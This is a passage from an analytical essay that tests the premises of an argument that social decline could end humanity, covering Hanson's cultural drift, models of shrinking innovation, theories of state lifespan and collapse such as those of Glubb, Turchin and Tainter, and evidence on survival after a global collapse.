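Hanson's best guess is a decline something like the fall of the Roman Empire. In this scenario, the world's population peaks within a few decades, then the economy shrinks and innovation slows. Societies become less liberal because they no longer need open institutions to keep up with inventive rivals. Over a few centuries, the Amish, the Haredim (ultra-Orthodox Jews) and similar groups become the majority, if they keep their high birth rates and most of their children. They might eventually become rich and peaceful, merge into a new shared culture and begin to drift too.

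At the 2024 Manifest conference, Hanson conceded that this outcome is "not existential", according to *Trying to understand Hanson’s Cultural Drift argument*. He later told Ivan that he did not think extinction was the main risk, and that he feared losing democracy, gender equality and open inquiry for a long time. People could recover from such a decline, so the theory cannot support the claim that social decline is more likely than AI to cause extinction. It could support a claim about permanent stagnation if the cycle of rise and fall never ended, but Hanson expects people to find a way out eventually.

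*Trying to understand Hanson's Cultural Drift argument* objects that if adaptive cultures replace a maladaptive one, selection seems to be working as it should. It adds that everything Hanson fears losing is something his own culture values, and asks why he doesn't just say that liberal societies have too few children and illiberal ones may replace them.

Hanson confirmed in the comments that this is the worry. He argues that Romans who liked their culture should have wanted to prevent its replacement, and says he describes cultures from the outside to persuade people that theirs is under threat. He also argues that because today's culture is global, its fall would probably be widely destructive. By the first argument, the danger depends on what people value. Someone who would be content with an Amish world has little reason to fear the replacement itself, though they might still fear the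 centuries of decline before it.

In the later essay *Considerations on Cultural Drift*, Ivan finds the reasoning suspiciously circular, because people want to save parts of their culture from selection, yet resisting selection is supposedly killing that culture. Hanson's advice is to choose a few things worth saving and combine them with habits that help a group last. This is not contradictory, because a person can value open inquiry for its own sake and still notice that it needs a next generation to practise it.

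### Why a shrinking economy would innovate less

Hanson assumes that the number of innovations people find each year is proportional to the size of the world economy. If output falls to half its peak, innovation falls to half its peak rate or less. In *Shrinking Economies Don't Innovate*, he concludes that innovation "grinds to a halt". A reader objected that it would only slow down, which is true of any particular year. If the economy halved every 60 years, the rate of innovation after 200 years would still be about a tenth of its peak. But its total output over its entire future would be finite, so on Hanson's assumption people would find only a finite number of further innovations.

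*How Much More Innovation Before Pause?* gives a formula for that amount. Imagine two economies that each produce one unit a year at the start. One doubles every D years, and the other halves every H years. Their total outputs are:

growing economy, over T years = (D ÷ ln 2) × (2^(T ÷ D) − 1)

shrinking economy, over all future time = H ÷ ln 2

Here ln 2 is a constant, about 0.69. Setting the totals equal removes it and leaves 2^(T ÷ D) = 1 + H ÷ D. Taking logarithms to base 2 gives Hanson's formula:

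T = D × log2(1 + H ÷ D)

Over its entire future, the shrinking economy therefore produces as much innovation as T more years of growth would have. If D and H are equal, T is just one doubling time.

In Hanson's main case, the economy doubles every 23.9 years, the average doubling time since 1980, until it starts to decline in 30 years. He assumes it then shrinks as fast as the population, which halves every 60 years at a fertility rate of 1.48. The base-2 logarithm of 1 + 60 ÷ 23.9, or 3.51, is 1.81, so T is 23.9 × 1.81, or 43.3 years. Adding the 30 years before the decline gives 73.3 years' worth of further innovation.

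| Halving time | Innovation after the turn | Total, including 30 years of growth |
|---|---|---|
| 30 years | 28.0 years' worth | 58.0 years' worth |
| 60 years | 43.3 years' worth | 73.3 years' worth |
| 120 years | 61.9 years' worth | 91.9 years' worth |

These are years of innovation at the pace of a growing economy, not calendar years. In the middle case, the first 60 calendar years of decline bring only 28 years' worth of innovation, and the remaining 15 years' worth is spread over all the time after that. Hanson also made a small error in matching the 120-year halving time to a fertility rate of 1.68. With replacement at 2.1, as in his other two cases, that rate gives a halving time of about 93 years and a total of about 85 years' worth of innovation.

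The total depends less on how fast the economy declines than on when the decline begins. Making the halving time four times as long adds only 34 years' worth. If the economy peaked in 2084, the year the UN's main projection gives for peak population, the total from 2026 would be about 101 years' worth. Hanson thought a century was the most anyone should expect.

### Jones's model of a vanishing population

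The economist Charles Jones (2022), in *The End of Economic Growth?*, reaches a similar result from the number of people rather than the size of the economy. In his simplest model, knowledge grows at a rate proportional to the population. A constant population therefore gives steady growth forever. If the population instead shrinks by a fraction η each year, the growth rate shrinks with it, and all the growth still to come adds up to a finite amount:

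final income per person = present income × e^(g ÷ η)

Here g is the present growth rate of income per person, and e is about 2.718. If g and η are both 1%, income per person eventually levels off at about 2.7 times its present level while the population shrinks towards zero. Jones calls this outcome the "Empty Planet".

In Jones's second version, each improvement is harder to find than the last, as case studies of research suggest, and income per person levels off at only 60% to 90% above its present level. If Hanson's 43 years' worth of innovation raised income by 1% a year, the total gain after the turn would be about 54%. Jones's second version gives 53% to 82% for a population that halves every 60 years. The two approaches agree closely, and in both people end up richer than they are now.

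Hanson's forecast is bleaker because it includes effects that neither calculation does. He expects a smaller economy to lose the savings from large-scale production, have more retired people to support and struggle to maintain complex systems. Jones acknowledges that living standards would fall if people also lost knowledge at a steady rate. He cites Tasmania, where technology declined over thousands of years, though the economist who drew attention to the case thought such losses probably mattered little for the world as a whole.

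Both results require the decline to continue indefinitely. In Jones's models, a population that stopped shrinking, even at a small size, would keep raising its living standards without limit, though more slowly if ideas were getting harder to find. Hanson is more pessimistic about a recovery because he measures new activity against everything people have already done. On his view, innovation would not properly restart until the economy had returned to about its former size.

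Jones also found that society can act too late. In a version of his model where society can choose its birth rate, acting early leads to endless growth in both population and income. But if society waits until productivity growth has fallen below about 0.1% a year, even the best policy leads to the Empty Planet, because by then there is so much knowledge per person that the ideas of additional children add little. The threshold depends on the numbers Jones chose, and he says that his results are "not a forecast". He says AI, an end to mortality or the growth of high-fertility groups could prevent this outcome.

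### Whether innovation depends on headcount

Ivan calls the prediction about innovation the weakest part of Hanson's argument, and quotes two leading scholars of cultural evolution, Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson. Boyd thinks specialised institutions have made scientific progress depend much less on population size than villagers' informal tinkering did. He would worry more if the population fell to 100,000. Richerson adds that formal education exposes people to far more technical knowledge than they could pick up alone.

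Hanson replies that Boyd is mistaken, probably because Boyd does not know the relevant economics. He argues that governments and firms have long tried to promote innovation, without much success. He also thinks small inventive communities could add little during a decline, because their work would be a tiny fraction of everything people had already done.

Better institutions could delay the slowdown for a long time, even if they could not prevent it. Suppose 0.2% of people do research, and a shrinking world gradually raises this to 3.2%. Those four doublings would offset four halvings of the population, which take 240 years at Hanson's middle rate. After that, the number of researchers would fall unless the share kept rising, which it cannot do forever. The claim that an endlessly shrinking population would run out of new ideas is therefore much better supported than the claim that innovation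 will pause within about a century.

AI could remove the limit, since machines can multiply while the population shrinks. Hanson allows for this, but he thought in *How Much More Innovation Before Pause?* that human-level AI would be hard to achieve in time. AI progress since then has made that doubt much less persuasive. He is more hopeful in *AI Solution to Cultural Drift?* that AI could end cultural drift.

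### What would count against the theory

Hanson's cultural drift hypothesis is hard to test because many outcomes are compatible with it. Rapid technological progress isn't evidence against it, since he expects progress in whatever individuals and firms can vary. Even a recovery in fertility might not refute it, because he considers low fertility only one symptom and expects culture to go wrong in other ways. He told Jim Rutt that he had little confidence about any single change in values, but guessed that a thousand of them together would be bad. In *Cultural Drift Of Digital Minds*, he says only that cultures are plausibly, though not obviously, drifting away from what is adaptive.

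Some observations would still make the theory less likely, especially if people agreed on them in advance.

- **Fertility recovers without replacement.** Several large countries return to replacement fertility for a generation because ordinary people change their habits, while high-fertility groups remain small. This would show that a shared culture can correct a serious mistake before another culture replaces it.
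- **Isolation makes no difference.** Fertility falls just as far in communities with little exposure to elite culture as in those with a lot, once researchers allow for income, schooling and city life. Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick's conjecture that modern life itself discourages births would then be the better explanation. The worldwide fall in fertility fits both theories, so it cannot decide between them.
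- **Norms diverge.** Surveys show countries growing further apart on marriage, child-rearing, religion and the role of women. Hanson's premise that variety has collapsed would then be out of date.
- **Other symptoms improve.** Researchers choose a list of supposed symptoms beforehand, follow them for 20 years in many countries and find as many improving as worsening. Choosing the list afterwards would prove little, because some trend is always getting worse.

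The claim about innovation needs a separate test, because it could be wrong even if cultures are drifting. Japan's population is already shrinking, but Japan alone is a poor test because it can use discoveries made elsewhere. Jones therefore focuses on the combined population of all the countries that produce new ideas. If that population shrank for several decades while human researchers kept making discoveries at the old pace, that would be evidence against both his model and Hanson's formula.

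## Whether social decline brings down states

The third premise of the social-decline argument is that bad trends break institutions. This does not follow even if Hanson is right that such trends will persist and spread. People who defend the premise often cite an experiment on mice, a 1934 book about sexual customs or an essay on the lifespans of empires.

### Mice, sexual customs and the 250-year empire

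In July 1968 John Calhoun, a researcher at the US National Institute of Mental Health, put four pairs of mice in a closed pen about 2.6 metres square, with plenty of food and water and no predators. *Death Squared* (Calhoun, 1973) reports that the population doubled about every 55 days until it reached 620, then grew more slowly and peaked at 2,200. By then mothers were wounding and abandoning their young. Many males neither fought nor courted, and did little but eat, sleep and groom themselves. No mouse born after day 600 survived. By June 1972 only 122 were left, and Calhoun projected that the last male would die the following May.

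The mice did not run out of supplies, since the pen had nesting space for 3,840 mice and a fifth of the nest sites were usually empty at the peak. Calhoun blamed the collapse on confinement. In the wild, young animals that fail to find a place in the group move away. In the pen they had to stay, and the resulting fighting wore down the males that defended territory and left nursing mothers unprotected. According to The Disappearing Spoon, a history podcast, Calhoun saw no logical reason why something similar could not drive humans extinct. But people can usually leave a crowded place, and a shrinking population becomes less crowded. Calhoun would answer that his mice did not recover as their numbers fell, because the later generations had never learned to court or raise young.

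Other experiments make that answer doubtful. Edmund Ramsden, a historian of science, told The Scientist that this was the first crowding experiment Calhoun ran to completion, so the famous result comes from one colony. The essay *Mouse Utopia*, on Gwern Branwen's website, found only two partial replications by other researchers. In 1966 Kessler mixed four strains of mice, and the population reached far higher densities. Fewer females became pregnant and many pups died, but the population stayed stable, and mice that Kessler moved to roomier quarters could breed again. In Hammock's main experiment, in 1971, the colony stopped growing before it became crowded.

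*Mouse Utopia* suggests that inbreeding or disease, rather than social breakdown, may have killed Calhoun's colony. Inbreeding is plausible because all the mice descended from four pairs of one laboratory strain. Calhoun reported taking bacterial cultures when the pen was fullest and finding no sign of an epidemic, so the essay is too quick to assert that nobody checked for disease. Bacterial cultures do not rule out viruses, however. Mice also have no institutions, so the experiment shows at most that one colony stopped breeding, which has more to do with fertility than with the failure of states.

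In *Sex and Culture* (1934), the British anthropologist J. D. Unwin compared the sexual rules of 80 non-literate peoples and a few civilizations such as Rome. He concluded that societies that restrict sex to marriage have more creative energy, and he claimed that those that relax the rules lose it within about three generations. Ginsberg (1935), in a review also titled *Sex and Culture*, noted that Unwin measured a people's "cultural condition" very narrowly, by the visible steps they took to stay on good terms with whatever powers they thought ruled the universe. Unwin ranked peoples who built temples above those who only honoured their dead.

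Unwin was therefore comparing one set of customs with another. Organised religions often regulate marriage and build temples, so marriage rules and temples would tend to occur together even if neither affected a society's energy. Because neighbouring peoples copy each other, the 80 societies also amount to far fewer than 80 independent cases. Most of these peoples had no state, so their customs cannot show what makes states fail.

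John Glubb, a British officer who had commanded Jordan's army, listed eleven fallen empires, from Assyria to Britain, in *The Fate of Empires and Search for Survival* (1976) and concluded that national greatness lasts about 250 years. In his account, an empire passes through ages of pioneers, conquest, commerce, affluence and intellect, and ends in decadence. He counted pessimism, frivolity, weaker religion, an influx of foreigners and a welfare state among the signs of decadence. Quillette's *Pasha Glubb and Avoiding the Fate of Empires* (2020) used the theory to suggest that Western dominance is in its final stages.

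Glubb's eleven durations all fall between 207 and 267 years, mostly because of how he chose his cases and dates. He admitted that the dates were "largely arbitrary". He ended the Roman Empire in AD 180, although emperors ruled in the West for almost 300 more years, and the Ottoman Empire in 1570, although it survived until 1922. He set aside Nebuchadnezzar's Babylonian Empire, which lasted about 74 years, on the grounds that it ended before its full span. He left out India and China because he knew nothing about them.

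The same freedom in choosing dates affects any prediction from his theory. Counted from independence in 1776, the United States reached 250 years in 2026. But Glubb counted the Roman Republic's years from when Rome came to dominate Italy, about 250 years after the republic's traditional founding. If American greatness began with the war against Spain in 1898, its 250 years would last until 2148.

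Glubb also never checked whether his signs of decadence were more common before a fall than at other times, as they would have to be to serve as useful warnings. His own account of Baghdad counts against them, because two of the signs, an influx of foreigners and a welfare state, were present at the city's high point. He places that high point in the reign of Harun al-Rashid, and reports that Arabs were already a minority in the city and that the first free public hospital opened in the same reign.

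Glubb noted that Spain remained an independent nation after losing its empire, and that Egypt and Syria merely changed rulers when the Ottomans conquered the Mamelukes. He was not writing about the end of civilization, and he did not think decadence permanently impoverished humanity.

### How long states last

Larger samples show no standard lifespan. Ciliberti (2025), in *On the Life Cycle of Empires*, examined 168 empires and found an average duration of 298 years. That is not far from Glubb's figure, but the standard deviation was 310 years, compared with about 18 for Glubb's list. Some empires lasted a few years, and the longest lasted around 2,000. A simple formula fits the data well:

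share of empires lasting at least t years = e^(−t ÷ 298)

By this formula only about 9% of empires would last between 207 and 267 years, the range that contains all eleven of Glubb's.

The formula also implies that an empire's chance of ending does not depend on its age. The probability that a surviving empire ends in a given year (the hazard rate) stays at about 0.34%. An empire that has lasted 250 years has a 43% chance of lasting another 250, and a new empire has the same chance of lasting its first 250. *The Life-Spans of Empires* (Arbesman, 2011) had already found this pattern in about 40 ancient empires.

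Scheffer, van Nes and colleagues (2023), in *The vulnerability of aging states*, disagree. They used survival analysis, which medical researchers use to study how the risk of death changes with age. It estimates the risk of a state ending at each age from the states that had lasted that long. According to Resilience's *States have a shelf life of about 200 years* (2024), they applied it to 324 states that existed between 2000 BC and AD 1800, and separately to 291 from another database, Seshat. In both, the risk rose steeply for about the first two centuries and then levelled off. Even on this account, states older than 200 years face a higher risk than young ones but have no fixed age at which they end.

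Differences in the samples may explain the disagreement. Ciliberti's database treats Rome and Byzantium as a single empire but counts every Chinese dynasty separately. His statistical test is also weak for this question, because he took the average in the formula from the same lifespans he then tested it on, which makes the fit look better than it is. The evidence for some ageing in young states is reasonably good, because two databases agree, though they probably overlap.

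Most of these endings were not collapses. Kemp (2024), in *The Mortality of States (MOROS) Dataset*, writes that the main database behind the survival analysis records any major change in a state's form, function or independence. This includes Rome's change from republic to empire and a coup that brought a new dynasty to power in China. Kemp hopes to separate true collapses from changes of ruler in later versions. Until then, the rising curve shows only that governments became more likely to be replaced or transformed as they aged.

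The survival studies also leave out social conditions. Scheffer and colleagues suggest that environmental damage, growing complexity, inequality or extractive institutions might weaken states over time, but they tested only age. Modern states may not follow the premodern curve. *Cliophysics*, a study of African countries since independence, found that in some of them the risk of a change of regime starts high, falls, and eventually rises again.

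### Turchin's stress index

Peter Turchin, who trained as an ecologist, has done the most to connect measured social conditions with political breakdown. He builds on structural-demographic theory, which the sociologist Jack Goldstone proposed to explain revolutions such as the English Civil War. According to the theory, the pressures behind a revolution build slowly enough to measure, although nobody can predict what will trigger it.

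Turchin describes three sources of pressure on a state. Ordinary people become poorer relative to the economy as a whole, which he calls popular immiseration. The number of rich and ambitious people outgrows the number of powerful positions, so they fight one another for those positions. The state runs up debts and loses public trust. Turchin gives most weight to the surplus of elites, because its frustrated members can organise and lead the discontented.

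Turchin and Korotayev (2020), in *The 2010 structural-demographic forecast for the 2010–2020 decade*, combine these pressures into one index by multiplying three terms:

political stress = popular pressure × elite pressure × state pressure

popular pressure = (1 ÷ relative wage) × share of people living in cities × share aged 20 to 29

elite pressure = (1 ÷ relative elite income) × (number of elites ÷ number of government jobs)

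state pressure = (national debt ÷ GDP) × share of people who distrust the government

"Relative" here means divided by GDP per person. The model calculates elite income indirectly, by assuming that elites share whatever the economy produces beyond workers' wages, so each one's income falls as their numbers grow. More elites also means more competition for each government job. Because the number of elites affects both income and competition, doubling it quadruples the elite term if nothing else changes. The number of elites grows faster when wages are low, because employers keep more of what workers produce and more people become rich.

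An invented example shows how sensitive the index is. Half the population works, and a tenth works for the government. Over several decades, the relative wage falls by a fifth, and elites grow from 2% to 3% of the population.

| Quantity | Before | After | Multiplies the index by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relative wage | 1.0 | 0.8 | 1.25 |
| Relative elite income | 25 | 20 | 1.25 |
| Elites per 100 government jobs | 20 | 30 | 1.5 |
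| Debt as a share of GDP | 40% | 60% | 1.5 |
| Share who distrust the government | 50% | 70% | 1.4 |

None of these changes is extraordinary, but together they make the index almost five times as high. Most of that rise comes from the decision to multiply, since the five increases average only 38%. The index can therefore rise steeply without a dramatic change in any of its parts.

### The forecast for 2020

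In 2010 Turchin wrote in *Nature* that the next decade was likely to bring growing instability in the United States and western Europe. Unrest in these countries had been declining for decades, but his index was rising.

Ten years later, Turchin and Korotayev compared the forecast with a database of riots and anti-government demonstrations through 2018. After 2010, both became about ten times as frequent in the United States, and the pattern was similar in Britain. France, Italy and Spain also had sharp increases. Turchin and Korotayev conclude that the forecast was accurate, and it was clearly right about the direction of change.

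Many historians doubt that political upheavals follow general laws. But even those who accept the approach have reasons to think that the success of Turchin's forecast is weaker evidence for the theory than it seems. Unrest was close to its lowest level in decades when he made the forecast, so it had far more room to rise than to fall. The index existed only for the United States and Britain, yet unrest rose in all five countries. A shared cause, such as the 2008 financial crisis or the ease of organising protests on social media, could explain that just as well. The test did not include a country with a low index to see whether it stayed calm.

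Turchin also expected trouble because his historical work describes a separate cycle of American violence, with peaks around 1870, 1920 and 1970 and another due around 2020. Turchin and Korotayev deliberately left this cycle out of their forecasting model, but it predicts the same American unrest as the model, so we cannot tell from the outcome which mechanism was responsible.

The biggest limitation for the social-decline argument is that Turchin and Korotayev counted protests and riots, because revolutions, purges and major government crises were too rare in mature Western democracies to analyse. Protests increased in these countries without their states failing. In the United States after 2010, peaceful demonstrations were also five times as common as riots, whereas riots had been more common in the 1960s.

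The historical record gives the theory broader support. Turchin and Korotayev list about twenty crises that researchers have studied, from the late Roman Republic to the Russian Revolution. But researchers chose almost all of them because a crisis had occurred. To find out how often high stress leads to breakdown, they would also need to study societies where stress was high and no crisis followed. Stress may also not be the usual reason states end. *Retrodicting the rise, spread, and fall of large-scale states* describes a computer simulation that assumes Turchin's mechanism is real. In it, stress destroyed only about 30% of states, and neighbours annexed the rest.

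### What happens to states in crisis

Turchin and his colleagues have also been building CrisisDB, a database of past societies that fell into crisis. In his book *End Times* (2023), Turchin reports on about a hundred of its cases. Around three-quarters led to revolution, civil war or both, and in about 60% the state disappeared, through conquest or by breaking apart. Rulers had about a 40% chance of being assassinated.

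The pressures Turchin describes do not by themselves determine whether a state falls. Some states, including Britain and Russia, faced strong pressures of this kind and got through them by reforming. Britain faced mass protest in the 1830s and 1840s from the Chartists, a working-class movement for the vote. Its government had already given more men the vote in 1832, and it later repealed the tariffs that kept bread expensive. After losing the Crimean War, Russia freed its serfs in 1861, which postponed its revolution by more than 50 years.

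The 60% figure applies to societies that were already in crisis, most of them premodern monarchies with hostile neighbours. To estimate the chance that a country with worsening social indicators will fall, we would also need to know how likely such a country is to enter a crisis, which we can't learn from a database of crises.

### Complexity and inequality as rival explanations

The anthropologist Joseph Tainter gives a different account in *The Collapse of Complex Societies* (1988). He argues that societies solve problems by becoming more complex, for example by adding officials, soldiers, laws and canals, all of which need upkeep. Early solutions tend to bring more benefit for the effort because people do the easy things first. A fifth canal, for example, costs about as much as the first but waters poorer land. Eventually more complexity brings little or no benefit, and the society has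 no reserves when a drought or invasion comes. Tainter defines collapse as a rapid loss of complexity, which can even make sense for people who were contributing more than they got back.

Rome is Tainter's best-known example. Its early conquests paid for themselves in treasure. Once the plunder stopped, the empire had to pay for garrisons and administrators out of ordinary harvests. Emperors put less and less silver in the coins and then raised taxes, until some farmers abandoned their land. Tainter rejected explanations based on decadence or lost vigour because they depend on the writer's own values and cannot be tested.

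Kemp's *Goliath's Curse* (2025) treats inequality as central to collapse. He uses "Goliath" for a society that a few people dominate by controlling food, land and weapons. In his account, the rulers take a growing share of the wealth and fight over it, while corruption spreads and the majority become poorer and less willing to defend the system. A shock that the society would once have survived can then destroy it. By one calculation cited in Resilience, the late western Roman Empire was three-quarters of the way to the greatest inequality theoretically possible.

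Tainter's mechanism would operate even under honest rulers, whereas Kemp's depends on what rulers take. A good test would be whether equal but complex states outlast unequal ones of similar complexity. Nobody can run this test with Kemp's database yet, because the database records dates but not causes. Ciliberti complains that most writers on collapse, including Tainter, offer examples where their theory works instead of data from many periods and regions. The complaint is fair, so Tainter's and Kemp's theories should be treated as plausible rather than established.

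### Where families, crime and mental health fit

Turchin, Tainter and Kemp disagree about a good deal, but their explanations of state collapse often involve public finances, elite conflict and inequality, and rarely the conditions that people usually mean by social decline.

| Condition | Its place in these theories |
|---|---|
| Distrust of government | Raises Turchin's stress index |
| Low birth rates | Eventually lower the index by reducing the share of people in their twenties, but may raise it through debt |
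| Crime | Turchin and Korotayev leave homicide out |
| Marriage and sexual customs | Central for Unwin, whose outcome was religious practice |
| Pessimism and weaker religion | On Glubb's list of signs, without a test |
| Mental illness and loneliness | No role in any of the theories |

The row on birth rates fits poorly with the decline argument. Turchin's index rises with the share of people in their twenties because young adults do most of the rioting and fighting. If that share fell from 16% to 12%, the index would fall by a quarter. Modern evidence also suggests that countries with younger populations are less stable. New Security Beat reported that, in data from 1972 to 2010, these countries had less often reached the rating "Free" for political rights and liberties, and had more often lost it. Small countries were an exception.

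An ageing population could still weaken a state by straining its budget, as it already strains US Social Security. Debt may then rise, and governments that break promises to pensioners may lose trust. Under Tainter's theory, a shrinking population may add a further problem, because half as many people would still have to maintain most of the same roads, pipes and borders. This is the most believable way a social trend could cause institutional trouble. No earlier state had a population as old as Japan's is now, so the danger cannot be judged from history. Japan's institutions have kept working through years of population decline and very high public debt.

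Researchers who study modern state failure have looked for predictors more directly. In 2010 the Political Instability Task Force, a group of academics funded by the US government, published a model that identified over 80% of outbreaks of instability two years ahead. It used a country's type of regime, its infant mortality, conflict in neighbouring countries and official discrimination against minorities. The researchers chose these four variables after trying many others. Divorce, depression and ordinary crime are not among the four, but this is limited evidence that they don't matter, because few poor countries have reliable figures on any of them.

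Organised crime can help to bring down a government, as it did in Haiti in 2024, when armed gangs shut the main airport and forced the prime minister, Ariel Henry, to resign. But Haiti's institutions were already very weak, and assassins had killed its president in 2021. Gangs that strong are as much a result of state failure as a cause, and they have little in common with a rise in burglary or assault in a country whose police and courts still work.

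There is therefore little evidence for the third premise. Severe inequality, feuding elites and bankrupt governments may well bring down states, but nobody has shown that more divorce, loneliness or depression does. A better defense of the premise would argue that social decline weakens public finances or trust in government, and show by how much.

### From one state to all of them

Even if the third premise were true, the fourth would require the breakdown to spread worldwide. At Ciliberti's hazard rate, an empire has about a 29% chance of ending within a century. If ten great powers each faced that risk independently, the chance that all ten would end in the same century would be about one in 280,000. Most of those endings would also be regime changes rather than collapses.

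But great powers are not independent. Resilience points to the 2008 financial crisis and Covid-19 as shocks that spread because countries are closely connected, and suggests that instability in a superpower could spread the same way. Tainter argued that a modern country cannot collapse alone, because its neighbours would absorb it or prop it up, so any future collapse would have to be global. If he is right, individual states should collapse less often than in the past, and the risk that matters is the collapse of the whole system. There has only ever been one such system, so survival analysis cannot estimate its hazard rate.

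## Whether a collapse would lead to extinction

The fifth premise of the social-decline argument is that societies would not recover from a worldwide collapse. But even if governments, power grids and long-distance trade failed everywhere, many people would probably survive the failure itself. Humanity would end only if all of the survivors' communities then died out.

### What past collapses did to populations

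| Collapse | Loss of population | Time to regain the old level |
|---|---|---|
| Black Death in Europe, 1347–1352 | About 40% | About 200 years |
| City of Rome, from the fifth century | Well over 90% | About 1,400 years |
| Classic Maya cities of the southern lowlands, about 800–1000 | Perhaps as much as 90% | Still not regained in much of the area |
| Indigenous peoples of the Americas, after 1492 | About 90% | Roughly 350 years for the total population, mostly through immigration |

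All of these figures are rough. Even for the Black Death, the best documented of the four, the mortality data are "scarce and highly fragmentary", according to *Palaeoecological data indicates land-use changes across Europe*.

The 40% figure for the Black Death comes from *Pandemics and Cities* (Jedwab, Johnson and Koyama, 2022), which found that cities regained their earlier populations within two centuries on average. But cities can refill by drawing people from the countryside, and *The ‘light touch’ of the Black Death in the Southern Netherlands* (Roosen and Curtis, 2018) argues that such migration has hidden how many people died there. *Four New Horsemen of an Apocalypse?*, however, also gives about two centuries for the population as a whole. The population therefore grew by only about 0.26% a year, partly because serious plagues kept returning.

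The Black Death killed people but left buildings, tools, livestock and farmland untouched, as Jedwab, Johnson and Koyama point out in *The Economic Impact of the Black Death* (2020). This made recovery unusually easy in one respect, since each survivor had more to work with, and output per person began to rise within a few years. A nuclear war would leave survivors less well equipped.

Rome had more than a million inhabitants at its peak and did not pass a million again until the 1930s, according to Happier World's *What If 99% of Humanity Vanished?*, a video that summarises a chapter by the philosopher William MacAskill. Nobody has a reliable count of losses across the whole western empire. Many people left the city after the empire lost the African provinces that had supplied Rome with grain, so the fall in its population does not measure deaths. Many Maya also moved away from the failing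 cities of the southern lowlands, and cities further north grew. Several million people speak Mayan languages today.

The depopulation of the Americas is the worst of the four cases. *Extinction of the human species* (ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins, 2025) cites an estimate that epidemics brought by Europeans killed 90% of the Indigenous population. The population of the Americas probably returned to its 1492 level around the mid-nineteenth century, but by then a large share of it was descended from European settlers and enslaved Africans, and many Indigenous societies never recovered.

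None of these collapses was global. The Black Death killed perhaps 5% to 14% of the world's people, and A Happier World reports that no collapse has ever killed more than 20%. Other societies always kept working and could send food, settlers or ideas. Hiroshima regained its population within a decade of the atomic bomb, but it could draw on the rest of Japan. After a worldwide collapse, there would be no outside help.

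### Why some people would probably survive

Luisa Rodriguez made the most detailed case for survival in 2020, when she examined whether a collapse would lead to extinction within about a generation. She defined collapse as the failure of nearly all the world's industrial food, water, power, transport and communication systems, along with effective government, for more than six months. She considered three disasters that might cause one.

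| Share of people killed at the start | Survivors | Other damage | Her verdict on extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4 billion | None | Exceedingly unlikely |
| 90% | 800 million | Ruined infrastructure and severe cooling | Very unlikely |
| 99.99% | 800,000 | The same, perhaps with biological weapons | Fairly unlikely |

A collapse caused by social decline would be closest to the mildest of these, since falling birth rates and failing institutions do not destroy cities or block sunlight. It might also kill far less than half the population.

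In Rodriguez's account, survivors would first live on what was already in shops, warehouses and grain stores. These supplies would last billions of people no more than about a year. She expects violent competition for them to reduce 4 billion survivors to between 10 and 100 million. The remaining goods could support that many people, perhaps for a decade or more. She calls this time the "grace period", because people could use it to learn to farm, fish and hunt. The planet could then support around 10 million hunter-gatherers, or possibly as many as 3 billion subsistence farmers.

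Many people would not need to learn how to produce their own food after a collapse. Rodriguez estimates that between 1 and 2 billion people already live by subsistence farming, and that at least 50 million of them would still have the land and skills to feed themselves. She acknowledges that well-equipped European explorers starved in places where local people lived comfortably. The British sailors of the Franklin expedition, for example, died in the Arctic because they could not hunt as the Inuit did. But she found nearly all the knowledge such expeditions had lacked in a popular survival handbook. This is weaker evidence than the number of working farmers, because someone who has read about seal hunting may still be unable to do it.

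Rodriguez estimates the minimum viable population, the smallest group with enough genetic diversity to repopulate the Earth, at between 100 and 1,000 people. Around 10 million Ashkenazi Jews, for example, are descended from about 350 people who lived 600 to 800 years ago. A group below the minimum would have more inherited illness but would not necessarily die out. Rodriguez thinks extinction would become more likely than not only if the number of survivors fell to somewhere between 80,000 and 8,000.

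Survivors would also live far apart, so a local drought or epidemic could not kill all of them. Suppose 8 million people remain in 800 groups of 10,000, and each group has a 99% chance of dying out. If their fates are independent, the chance that all of them die out is:

0.99^800 ≈ 1 in 3,000

With 80 groups of 100,000 people, the result is 45%, although a group that large is much less likely to lose every member.

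As Rodriguez acknowledges, the weak point in this calculation is the assumption that each group's survival is independent of the others'. If there is a 5% chance of something that kills every group at once, the probability of extinction is at least 5%, however many groups there are. Uncertainty about conditions has a similar effect. Suppose there is a one-in-ten chance that the world is so badly damaged that each group has a 99.99% chance of dying out. All 800 would then probably die out, and the overall probability of extinction would rise from 1 in 3,000 to about 9%. Almost all the risk therefore comes from dangers that the survivors share.

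Rodriguez also says her work is preliminary. She spent five to ten hours on whether people could survive without modern systems, and an hour or two on conflict. She did not consider the possibility of a second catastrophe or centuries of stagnation. But her main conclusion does not depend on precise estimates, because the gap between billions of people and a thousand is so large. ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins, reviewing the wider literature, likewise call extinction "a very high bar", even for several disasters combined.

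Haydn Belfield, who has written a book chapter on collapse and recovery, reaches a similar view. In a comment on A Happier World's transcript, he summarised his conclusion that a collapse would be unlikely to lead to extinction or permanently prevent recovery, though neither outcome can be ruled out. He thinks it matters more which political and ethical systems would dominate a recovered world, since they might be much worse than today's.

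### Why recovery might fail

Surviving a collapse is much easier than recovering from it. A few million farmers could live for thousands of years without rebuilding an industrial society, and that could still be an existential catastrophe.

One obstacle to rebuilding is fuel, because people have used up much of the coal near the surface that the first industrial societies burned. A Happier World expects 80 million survivors to industrialise again, but warns that this would be incredibly hard if easily accessible coal had run out. The essay *irrecoverable collapse*, posted on the Effective Altruism Forum, mentions charcoal as a possible substitute but leaves open whether it would work. Survivors would have some advantages over the people of 1750, including scrap metal, books and the knowledge that electricity and vaccines are possible. These would help most if rebuilding started soon, because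 machines would rust and the people who know how to run them would die.

*irrecoverable collapse* also addresses whether a second Scientific Revolution would be certain. Farming began independently in several parts of the world, so people would very likely reinvent it if they lost it. Modern science and industry arose only once and then spread. One case is too few to tell whether they were bound to appear eventually or depended on luck.

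Another worry is that modern societies depend on the same systems. *No Place to Hide?* (Jehn, Rössler and colleagues, 2026) reviewed research on how different regions would cope with nuclear war, huge eruptions, asteroid impacts, pandemics and long power grid failures. It found no place resilient to all of them. Australia came closest, but it would still need continued trade and international cooperation. This is evidence against any country carrying on much as before. It is weaker evidence for extinction, since a country can lose its grid, imports and most of its people and still have survivors.

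Jehn and colleagues also found that research repeatedly identifies trust, social cohesion and good government as sources of resilience. Social decline could therefore make a disaster deadlier by weakening them. Such decline would affect how many people died in the first few years much more than whether a fishing village in Chile survived.

### Whether the population would grow back

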